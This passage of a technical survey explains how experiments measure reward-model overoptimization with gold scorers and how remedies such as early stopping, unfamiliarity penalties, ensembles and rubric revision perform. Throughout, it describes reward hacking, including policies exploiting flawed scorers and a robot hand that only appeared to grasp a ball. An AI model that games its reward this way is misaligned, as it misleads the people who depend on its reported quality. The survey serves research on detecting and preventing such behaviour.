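To find out how much a flawed scorer reduces quality, experimenters need a measure of quality that does not depend on that scorer. Human labelers can provide one, but plotting a whole curve takes a very large number of judgments. Many experiments therefore replace the labelers with a gold scorer, a large reward model whose ratings the experimenters treat as the truth.

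A base model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and the gold scorer labels the better answer in each pair. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from these labels as it would from human ones. The experimenters then use the proxy to select outputs or train a policy, applying more and more optimization, and have the gold scorer rate the results. If the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the experiment shows overoptimization. The gold scorer is usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this difference in size imitates the gap between human preferences and the simpler preferences that a network of limited size can capture.

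### The first curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this design. The gold scorer had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold scorer labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher, and the researchers kept 10% of the pairs for testing. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs.

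As optimization against the proxy grew stronger, the average gold score first rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the results, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model and the gain is the rise in the average gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors overtake the improvement. (The second curve is infinitely steep at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small changes.)

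The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 candidates. The gain is 1 there and falls back to zero at 16 nats. If a better proxy halves β, the highest possible gain doubles to 2, but the peak moves to 16 nats, which takes about 24 million candidates. With 60,000 candidates, the gain would already be 1.91. So with a good enough proxy, a developer using best-of-n may run out of computing power before the gain starts to fall.

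Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. Predicting new data is better evidence for a formula than fitting old data closely, because an experimenter who tries enough formulas can often find one that fits. The researchers could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is the score a developer can see.

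Larger proxies did better, and α and β changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, though, one value of α fit every size and only β changed. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy fails on outputs unlike those it was trained on.

More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A proxy that assigns 50% to each answer in every pair has an average training penalty of log 2, or 0.693. Averaged over proxy sizes, the penalty on test pairs was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes through the same 2,000. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655, so the proxies needed more data rather than more training time. Larger proxies needed almost as many comparisons as small ones to cross the threshold,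 but Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of their other internal results and could be a quirk of the setup.

The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers expected. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same, although a more capable policy could plausibly have found the proxy's errors sooner. The experiment compared only two policy sizes, and both models were far weaker than current ones.

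At a given KL divergence, runs with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one, but their gold scores were no better. The penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak true score and to decline from it. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A policy can change in many ways that don't affect the score, and all of them add to the divergence. A KL limit that works for best-of-n is therefore a poor guide to the right limit for reinforcement learning.

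### Repeating the experiment

Later experiments found the same rise and fall with other models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used a gold scorer based on Llama3-8B and a much smaller proxy, TinyLlama. A proxy trained on 20,000 comparisons was less accurate than one trained on a larger set, and overoptimization began earlier with it. The two sets also contained different prompts, so accuracy may not be the only cause.

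*Rubric Dropout* (2026) extends the finding to rubrics, lists of criteria for grading an answer. In one run, the experimenters trained the policy on medical questions and measured its gold score on a separate set of hard health questions. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

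The formula for reinforcement learning also predicts the effect of replacing the proxy during training. Suppose developers divide a distance d into k equal rounds and train a new proxy on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gain increases by β × d × log k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied repeated rounds with a gold scorer and found that overoptimization tended to decrease as the proxies came closer to the gold scorer's preferences. This conflicts with the assumption that β stays the same, though in the developer's favor. The choice of starting policy for each round also mattered, and several ways of choosing it often failed to undo early damage.

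### How the gain grows with the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, but Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. Their upper bound on a policy's gain implies that, when data is the limiting factor, the gain can grow no faster than the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. They then tested whether real proxies follow that pattern.

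Their gold scorer had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A base model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of user questions, giving 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 comparisons in all. In each setting, they trained ten proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, found the n with the highest average gold score, and recorded the gain at that peak.

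They also applied the exponential reweighting formula, instead of best-of-n, to the same 8,192 answers. In some runs they added noise by drawing each label at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gains that a linear function of √(log M) explains.

| Proxy parameters | Labels | Best-of-n | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
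| 0.6 billion | Exact | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Exact | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 96.3% | 95.3% |
| 4 billion | Exact | 97.2% | 97.0% |

The 97% to 99% range in the paper's abstract covers only the exact labels. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy labels need more comparisons before the errors average out. The formula fits even though real gold scores don't follow the normal distribution that the theory assumes. On all four prompts whose scores they plotted, there was a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

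The results clearly rule out some alternatives to √(log M). For the smallest proxy with exact labels and best-of-n, a gain proportional to M has an R² of only 57.1%, and one proportional to √M has 80.3%. But log M reaches 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fits the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) does. These two formulas are hard to tell apart between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. That range splits into two 22-fold increases, from 600 to 13,400 and from 13,400 to 300,000. Under √(log M), the first increase brings 54% of the total gain and the second 46%, while under log M each brings half. Statistical tests favored √(log M) for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but not for the smallest. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is much stronger than the evidence for √(log M) specifically.

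The experiment also didn't separate the number of comparisons from the number of prompts. Each increase in M added new prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The gains may come more from the variety of prompts than from the number of comparisons. Collecting another 300 comparisons on each existing prompt might produce a different curve.

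The recorded peaks are also higher than a developer could expect to reach, because Aouad and colleagues used gold scores to find the best n. A developer without a gold scorer has to guess it, and the paper's formula describes the height of the peak but not how steeply quality falls beyond it. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

### Overoptimization without a separate scorer

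If the trouble comes from exploiting a fixed scorer, removing the scorer might seem to solve it. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a policy on comparisons with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It takes the reweighting formula, solved for the score, and puts it into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels, and the score of each answer becomes

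s(y) = b × log(p(y)/p₀(y))

Training changes the policy p so that these scores give the labelers' actual choices a high probability. The policy therefore contains its own scorer, s, which rates an answer by how much more likely the policy is to write it than the base model is.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different penalties for misjudged pairs. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of b for each method. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

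In all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. When b was small, which let the policy move far from the base model, most runs peaked after a quarter of a pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so these results do not show which is right.

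This probably happens because the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write answers A, B and C. One labeler prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated C. DPO's penalty is lowest when s(A) = s(B). This is true of a policy that writes A half the time and B half the time, but also of one that writes each of them 1% of the time and C 98% of the time. Nothing in the data counts against the second policy, even if C is nonsense. In a small simulated task, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods shifted a substantial share of probability to sequences outside the data.

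The models with 1 billion parameters overoptimized almost immediately. Those with 6.9 billion declined less, and with IPO they declined little or not at all. Gao and colleagues found that larger scorers were more robust, and in DPO the policy is also the scorer, so enlarging one enlarges the other. The benefit of size here therefore need not conflict with the earlier finding that policy size hardly matters.

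Rafailov and colleagues also checked how accurately each policy's internal scorer predicted preferences. Among models of the same size, this accuracy had no visible relation to the quality of the summaries, so it would have given a developer almost no help in choosing a DPO model that writes well.

### Human ratings and wrong numbers

Human ratings show the same pattern, so it is not an artifact of gold scorers. Stiennon and colleagues optimized several policies to different degrees against an early version of their reward model, then asked labelers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, labelers liked the summaries less while the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices.

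"Learning to summarize from human feedback" also used best-of-n to select summaries by ROUGE, a word-overlap score. Quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only to imitate people, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on summaries from models trained with human feedback. The reward models agreed with labelers 62% of the time on that second group, whose summaries were better.

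Some errors are detectable without a human rating or a gold scorer. If a German sentence contains the year 1970, its English translation should contain it too. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used such checks on COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. COMET's scores matched human ratings better than word-overlap scores such as BLEU did.

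COMET normally compares a translation with a reference written by a person. To use it for selection, Amrhein and Sennrich drew 100 translations of each sentence and calculated each one's average COMET score with the others as references. They then selected the translation with the highest average, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. In one case, the German source gave 1970 as the year a musician left his band, but the selected translation gave 1980.

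A manual check found that 7.2% of numbers were wrong when an older version of COMET selected the translation, 16.6% with a newer version, and 4.4% with BLEU. Searching for a highly probable translation without a scorer preserved the most numbers. There was a similar weakness with personal names in translations into German.

An earlier test had not revealed the problem, because COMET usually scored a correct translation above a copy with altered numbers. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so their ranking depends on how much each error lowers the score. Amrhein and Sennrich altered a human translation and recorded the drop in its average score. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average, changing a name by 0.068, and changing an ordinary noun by 0.232. A candidate with the wrong year could therefore outscore one with a misspelled noun, even though COMET penalized both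 errors.

They then retrained COMET with about 61,000 additional examples in which they had altered numbers or names and lowered the scores. The retrained version made fewer of these mistakes, but it still did worse than at least one of the two word-overlap scores on every measure. The experiment covered only one scorer and one language pair, with a translation model that was modest even for its time. The method is still useful because choosing outputs by their scores exposes faults in the scorer that an ordinary accuracy test misses.

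### Errors the gold scorer shares

A gold scorer is also a model, and it can make the same errors as the proxy. If both overrate confident mistakes, selection will produce more of them and the gold score will rise. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings. Their proxies and gold scorer all came from the GPT-3 family. Aouad and colleagues used a gold scorer based on Llama and proxies based on Qwen, which should reduce the overlap but may not remove it.

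Translation research offers direct evidence that scorers share errors. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) drew 128 translations of each text from Gemini 1.0 Pro and used a range of scorers to select among them. Greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, averaged 82.3 on XCOMET-XXL, a neural scorer. Selecting with MetricX, a different neural scorer, raised that average to 85.5. Human raters then examined 400 passages for each of six language pairs and judged selection by a single scorer no better than greedy decoding overall. An experimenter who had used XCOMET-XXL as the gold scorer would have reported a clear improvement that the human raters did not find.

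Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the neural scorers favored fluent but inaccurate translations. In earlier human evaluations, raters preferred translations selected this way to greedy ones, so the lack of improvement may depend on the translation model and the languages. The result still shows that being a different model is not enough to make a second learned scorer an independent check.

Gold-scorer experiments also don't measure the difference between what labelers choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A proxy trained on labels that reward the appearance of success learns the wrong standard, and comparing it with the gold scorer would not reveal this. For both reasons, these experiments probably understate the damage from errors that the two scorers share. They can also overstate the damage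 if strong selection produces good but unusual answers that the gold scorer underrates.

In the following sample from the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a gold scorer makes a plain mistake. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy had 12 million parameters.

| Candidates (n) | Selected answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
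| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled to look for fossils | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets in water and damages cars | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold scorer correctly marked the tornado down, which exposed the proxy's error. But it rated the pothole above the sponge, so by this experiment's standard, best-of-30,000 gave a better answer than best-of-10.

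## Experiments that test remedies

An experimenter who can measure true quality can also test whether a remedy keeps that quality from falling. The remedies tested so far limit how strongly a program selects for high scores, penalize outputs unlike those the scorer was trained on, combine several scorers, or revise the scorer during training. Some add information about quality that the original scorer lacked, while others only use the existing scores more carefully, which can limit the damage but doesn't correct the scorer's errors.

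### Stopping in time

HedgeTune, a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the point at which stronger selection stops paying off. It needs a sample of outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score. The program replaces each proxy score with its percentile u and estimates t(u), the average true score at that percentile. For best-of-n, it then finds the n that solves

∫ t(u) × (1 + n log u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

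with u running from 0 to 1. The left side is the rate at which the average true score changes as n grows. For soft best-of-n, the equivalent condition is that percentile and true score have zero covariance among the selected outputs, so leaning harder on the score would gain nothing.

A rate of zero marks a turning point, which may not be the best setting. In the earlier counterexample, where true quality was u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, the equation has one solution at a peak near n = 4 and another at a trough near n = 26, but n = 1,000 gives a better result than either. A developer who already has the true scores can avoid this problem by calculating the average true score for every n and choosing the n with the highest average.

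Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on a scoring flaw they had built. They generated 60,000 answers to a single summarization prompt and set the true score equal to the proxy score, except among the top-scoring answers, where the true score fell as the proxy rose. HedgeTune found the peak in the true score. When the flaw affected the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n at its best setting beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% from roughly n = 50 onwards. The flaw had exactly the shape that the method assumes, so this test mainly confirms that the method's arithmetic is correct.

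The second test used a gold scorer and proxies with only 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the gold score rose and then fell as n increased, the tuned n was at the peak, and soft best-of-n could keep the gold score at its peak value as n increased further. Some proxies' scores disagreed with the gold scores throughout, and for those proxies the best setting was no selection.

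The true scores provide the new information here, so the method depends on which outputs are in the sample. With the one-in-1,000 flaw from the earlier example, a random sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no flawed ones, and HedgeTune would then give no reason to stop. A better approach would be to draw 10,000 outputs, rank them by proxy score and have people check the top 20, about ten of which should be flawed. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a judge model or a larger reward model as a cheaper source of true scores, but any error it shares with the proxy will go unnoticed.

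Huang and colleagues designed their chi-squared method to make a large n safe rather than to find the right n. They tested it on school mathematics (the GSM8K dataset), harder mathematics (MATH), and exam questions in mathematics and chemistry, using four reward models of different sizes as scorers. In the main comparison, the base model was Phi-3-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, and both methods could use up to 8,192 candidates per question.

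With the smallest reward model on GSM8K, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest reward models on GSM8K, both methods raised accuracy by between 12% and 13%. The chi-squared method had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations of dataset and reward model, but the reported margins of error overlap in all except the smallest reward model on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues suspect that the methods performed similarly because every answer was either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n is close to optimal in that case.

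The comparison also favored their method, because they chose the best penalty strength b for it but left n at 8,192 for best-of-n. The results are good evidence that the method avoids a late collapse, but weak evidence that it finds better answers than best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Choosing b well also requires some true scores, just as choosing n does.

### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

Chi-squared selection limits how far any output's probability can rise, whether or not the scorer is likely to be wrong about that output. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) call this overly conservative and propose an alternative called caution, which lowers the score of any candidate that looks unlike the text on which the scorer is reliable.

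A reward model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns it into long lists of numbers. Yu and colleagues freeze the reward model and train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the numbers that come out of the tenth layer. The training texts are up to 5,000 of the base model's own answers to GSM8K questions, and nobody has to mark them right or wrong. The predictor becomes accurate on typical answers and stays inaccurate on unusual ones, so its squared error, e(y), serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The penalized score is

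r(y) − λ × e(y)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The program first rescales scores and errors so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

Suppose one candidate has a score of 2.5 and an error of 3, and another has a score of 1.5 and an error of −0.5. Plain best-of-n returns the first. With λ = 0.8, the penalized scores are 0.1 and 1.9, so the program returns the second. The method is called caution, after a reinforcement learning technique called curiosity, because it penalizes prediction error where curiosity rewards an agent for reaching situations that a predictor handles badly.

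The tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model, with n from 1 to 512. MATH-500 is a set of harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, mostly outside mathematics. The predictor was not trained on either. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| What the program selects by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
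|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the decline. The paper says accuracy with caution rises steadily with n, but its table shows a small drop from the peak. The paper also reports a 15.5% improvement over the reward model's final accuracy, a relative figure that compares caution's best result with plain selection's worst. At n = 512, caution's accuracy is 9.6 percentage points higher than plain selection's.

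In the other two columns, which cover the harder datasets, the program did best without the reward model. On BIG-Bench Hard, adding the reward model to the penalty halved the final accuracy, from 22.1% to 11.0%. The reward model alone peaked at 17.3%. Because the sweep began at n = 1, where no selection takes place, the base model's unaided accuracy was at most about 17.3%. The penalty alone therefore beat picking a candidate at random, although it does not measure whether an answer is correct.

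Much of the penalty's benefit seems to come from formatting. The GSM8K prompt asks for the final number on a marked last line, which the base model's answers typically include. The reward model gave high scores to long, detailed answers that left it out. It ranked a wrong answer to a question about laundry first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved that answer down to 996th. The penalty also moved a short, correct answer to a question about a pet shop from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most answers contain the right number but not all present it as instructed, so the penalty helps by filtering out the badly formatted ones. A one-line rule that discards answers without the required last line could do that too, and comparing it with caution would show how much the predictor adds.

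Even on GSM8K, the reward model contributed little. At n = 512, the penalty alone reached 80.3%, and the reward model added 0.8 points to that. When Yu and colleagues varied λ, accuracy at n = 512 rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 81.0% at λ = 0.8, then slipped to 79.8% at λ = 1. (They label λ = 1 "caution only", so the program apparently multiplied the reward model's score by 1 − λ, which the published formula does not do. They also give the standard setting as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another.)

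The results show that a scorer can be worse than none on tasks very different from those it was trained on, and that the best weight for it can be zero. They don't show that developers should stop using scorers altogether. Yu and colleagues could see when the scorer did harm because they had the correct answers. A developer without those answers could not tell from the penalized scores alone whether a new task resembled GSM8K or BIG-Bench Hard.

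The predictor adds information about how typical an answer is, not whether it is correct. If the base model usually makes a certain mistake, that mistake is familiar to the predictor and isn't penalized, while a rare correct answer is. Using agreement among samples as a score has the same weakness. Yu and colleagues expect caution to work for safety too, but they tested it only on reasoning problems, and a harmful answer can be entirely typical of a model.

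Further tests suggest that the predictor has to be accurate, but not too accurate. Versions that copied the reward model's architecture reproduced its numbers more accurately but scored 78% to 80% on GSM8K, compared with 81% to 82% for simpler versions. A very accurate predictor makes small errors even on unusual answers, so its errors no longer distinguish them. When Yu and colleagues trained the predictor to match a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's layers, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

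### Averaging several scorers

A developer can also train several reward models and combine their ratings in an ensemble, for example by taking the average or the lowest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that this helps. *Helping or herding?*, published later that year by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

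Shared errors limit the benefit of averaging scorers. Suppose that true scores have a variance of 1 and each scorer's errors also have a variance of 1, as in the first example of selection under noise. With one scorer, best-of-16 reaches an average true score of 1.25. Averaging five scorers with independent errors reduces the error variance to 0.2 and raises the true score to 1.61, close to the 1.77 that a perfect scorer would reach. But if half of each scorer's error variance comes from a component that all five share, the result is only 1.40. Adding more scorers of the same kind cannot raise it above 1.44, because averaging does not reduce the shared component.

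Shared errors matter even more when flaws are rare. If only one of five scorers misses a convincing invented reference, the lowest of the five ratings will still be low. If all five miss it, the average and the lowest rating will both be high, and the ensemble gives no protection. Reward models trained on the same comparisons, or built from the same language model, are likely to share these errors. An ensemble therefore adds independent information only to the extent that its members learned from different data or work in different ways. The translation experiments of Kovacs and colleagues show that even separately developed scorers can agree on the wrong output.

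In their 2025 review of earlier work, Khalaf and colleagues report that ensembles and other remedies for selection have had mixed success and require extra computation. Several newer projects keep a single main scorer and change it, or its instructions, while the policy is training.

### Revising the judge's instructions during training

Judge models usually rate one answer or compare two at a time, so they miss problems that are visible only across many outputs. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that 94% of the outputs from a policy that scored well with a gold scorer shared the same opening line. Each output might deserve its rating when read alone.

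In Meta Policy Optimization, Kim and colleagues have an upper model revise the judge's rubric at fixed intervals. The upper model receives the task description, a random sample of recent prompts, the answers from the policy (the model being trained), the current rubric, the judge's scores and any available reference solutions.

The upper model first checks whether the scores look accurate and whether the policy is exploiting a loophole. It then writes a revised rubric for each sampled answer, with new criteria, examples or a wider range of marks. Finally, it merges these drafts into one rubric, which the judge uses until the next revision.

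Kim and colleagues tested this mainly on argumentative essays. The policy was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, and the judge and upper model each had 32 or 72 billion parameters. Training used about 26,000 writing prompts and included 40 revisions of the rubric. Kim and colleagues then had GPT-4o judge 10,000 pairs of essays from the trained models and converted its choices into Elo ratings, which rank competitors by wins and losses. Policies trained with revised rubrics ranked above those trained with fixed ones, including one written by experts and one refined by GPT-4o before training. A larger judge improved the results more than a larger upper model did, and the best combination used the 72-billion-parameter model in both roles.

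The training reward is a poor measure of progress in this experiment because the revisions kept raising the maximum score. The ranking therefore depends on GPT-4o. If GPT-4o and the Qwen models share a bias, such as favoring essays that visibly address many criteria, lengthening the rubric with every revision could raise the Elo rating without improving the essays. Human ratings would be a better test.

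Unlike the judge, the upper model receives several answers together with their scores, so it can detect a trick that the policy repeats. For mathematics problems it may also receive a reference solution, which is independent evidence of quality, but for essays it has only the text and its own assessment of the writing. If the judge and the upper model are copies of the same network, they will probably miss the same bad arguments, and a clearer rubric will not help with those.

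*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a related method, Dynalize, which does not change the main reward model. Periodically, a separate language model searches the policy's outputs and scores for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes a penalty for each. A judge then applies the accumulated penalties to every new output. The experiments covered creative writing and clinical counseling. With the reward model alone, its score kept rising while results on outside benchmarks declined.

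The experimenters also retrained the reward model on the habits Dynalize had discovered. This did not prevent reward hacking, and neither did training on longer conversations with a simulated user. In both cases, adding Dynalize gave better results than using the reward model alone. Adjusting the scorer with a list of known bad habits is evidently not enough. The policy may start making errors that are not yet on the list, which a penalty written later can still catch.

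Retraining a reward model is more reliable if each new example has passed a check that doesn't depend on that model. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) trains a policy to answer questions about long documents, using a reward model to rate the passages that the policy picks out as evidence. It retrains the reward model as the policy improves, but only on ratings that are consistent with the outcome of the task. This check is imperfect because a policy can reach the right answer from the wrong passage.

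At the other extreme, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* uses no human labels, outside reward models or stronger teachers. One model writes criteria for each question and receives a reward of 1 if a small, frozen judge using them ranks a pair of answers correctly, and 0 otherwise. But the pairs come from the policy's own output, so the standard of correctness does too. The criteria can make that standard explicit and easier for a small judge to apply, but they add no outside evidence that it is sound.

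### Rating the judge's own analyses

*ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to compare two answers and also to compare two of its own analyses. When comparing answers, the model writes an analysis and then names the better answer.

Qin and colleagues created training examples for the second task by running the model several times on the same pair of answers. When its verdicts differed, they matched an analysis that led to the correct verdict with one that led to the wrong verdict, and trained the model to prefer the first. They mixed about 3,400 such examples with 13,700 ordinary comparisons.

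In use, the model writes eight analyses of a pair. For each analysis, the program averages the probabilities of the 10% of tokens that the model gave the lowest probabilities. It picks the analysis with the highest average as the anchor. The model then compares each of the other seven analyses with the anchor. The program decides the final verdict by a vote among the analyses that the model rates above the anchor, and includes the anchor if there is a tie or if no analysis beats it.

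The table shows results for a model with 4 billion parameters. Accuracy is an average over four benchmarks. Consistency is the share of pairs, across five benchmarks, for which the model picks the right answer in both orders of presentation.

| Version | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.7% | 54.3% |
| Trained on ordinary comparisons | 73.5% | 59.7% |
| Trained on both kinds of example | 75.2% | 61.7% |
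| The same, with eight analyses and voting | 76.4% | 64.5% |

Consistency improved more than accuracy, but the final model still fails on more than a third of pairs in at least one order. Results were less even for an 8-billion-parameter model. Its average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 77.3%, but on one of the four benchmarks it scored 73.3%, below the 76.0% it reached when trained on ordinary comparisons alone.

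Two controls help show where the benefit comes from. Replacing the second kind of example with the same number of extra ordinary comparisons lowered average accuracy on two benchmarks from 80.3% to 79.1%, so the analyses taught the model something that more ordinary comparisons did not. In the voting stage, choosing the voters at random instead of by comparison with the anchor lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 80.9%. Self-examination therefore adds about one point at that stage and takes roughly twice the computation of a simple vote.

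The model gets independent information only during training, from labels that mark which verdict was correct. The labels don't assess the reasoning, so a poor analysis that reaches the right verdict still counts as the better one. Qin and colleagues argue that comparing analyses in pairs reduces this risk, because the model has to learn only which of the two is more reasonable. In use, the model gets no new evidence, so it can catch a mistake that it makes in some of its eight analyses but not one that it makes in all of them.

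The benchmarks also don't show whether ReflectRM would be a better reward in training. According to earlier work reviewed in *EvoRS*, it would then have to distinguish between the policy's own answers to the same question. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* gives a reason for doubt. It trained policies with two kinds of judge model, those trained to write out their reasoning and those that give only a verdict. Policies trained with the verdict-only judges generally reached higher gold ratings, although the smallest policy did better with a judge that reasoned first (1,048 Elo points against 1,013). The paper suggests, but did not test, that the reasoning judges may have learned arguments that support the labels in their training data but become unreliable once the policy's outputs change.

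## Experiments in which the model's own agreement or judgment is the score

Scoring a model's answers by its own agreement or judgment is easy because it requires no labels or outside judge. A program can count how often the model gives the same answer, or ask the model whether its answer is right. Using these scores raised accuracy considerably in several experiments, but in some of them accuracy later fell while agreement kept rising.

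### Voting, and choosing a chain of reasoning

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, is the mildest use of a model's own agreement as a score. The program samples several solutions to a question and returns the most common final answer. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. The majority of 15 samples is right 79% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 21% of the time. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, voting makes the answers much more consistent but leaves average accuracy at 50%.

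Voting works better when the wrong answers differ. If each sample has a 40% chance of being the right answer and a 5% chance of being each of twelve wrong ones, the right answer wins a vote among 15 samples more than nine times in ten. A model can therefore be wrong most of the time and still gain from voting, as long as no single mistake is more common than the right answer.

Voting ignores the reasoning behind an answer. *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Alignment Score for the reasoning itself. The score compares a model's chain of steps with a reference chain that people have checked, so it doesn't rely purely on the model's agreement with itself. It measures how the steps relate to each other, not whether they are true.

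For each pair of steps, a classifier estimates the probabilities that one step entails the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The program computes the entropy of these three probabilities, which is low when the classifier is confident. It rescales the entropies for all pairs in a chain so that they sum to one, does the same for the reference chain, and calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence D between the two lists. The score is 100 × (1 − D).

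Entropy measures the classifier's confidence regardless of which relation it rates most likely. The entropy is 0.57 bits whether the classifier gives 90% to entailment or to contradiction, with 5% for each of the other two relations. A chain whose steps contradict each other can therefore match a sound reference. The rescaling also loses information. When both chains have two steps, each has only one pair of steps, whose share is always 1, so the score is 100 regardless of what the steps contain.

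Wang and colleagues tested eight models on 1,024 multiple-choice questions from ScienceQA and ARC-Challenge. Average scores ranged from 76 for Falcon-7B to 84 for DeepSeek-R1 and correlated at 0.83 to 0.88 with the models' results on three well-known benchmarks. But the reported standard deviations were 15 to 17 points, about twice the gap between the best and worst models. The score may therefore be useful for ranking models on average but too noisy to reliably pick the best of one model's chains.

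Wang and colleagues also use the score to select chains. One method returns the highest-scoring sampled chain. Another takes a majority vote on the answer, then returns the highest-scoring chain that reached the winning answer. This second method can't change the answer, so it is exactly as accurate as plain voting, and any improvement is in the explanation. They report that higher scores are associated with higher accuracy and with better coherence and readability ratings from a judge model. They limit their tests to chains of one to four inferences, partly because people find longer reference chains hard to build reliably.

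### Revising against written principles

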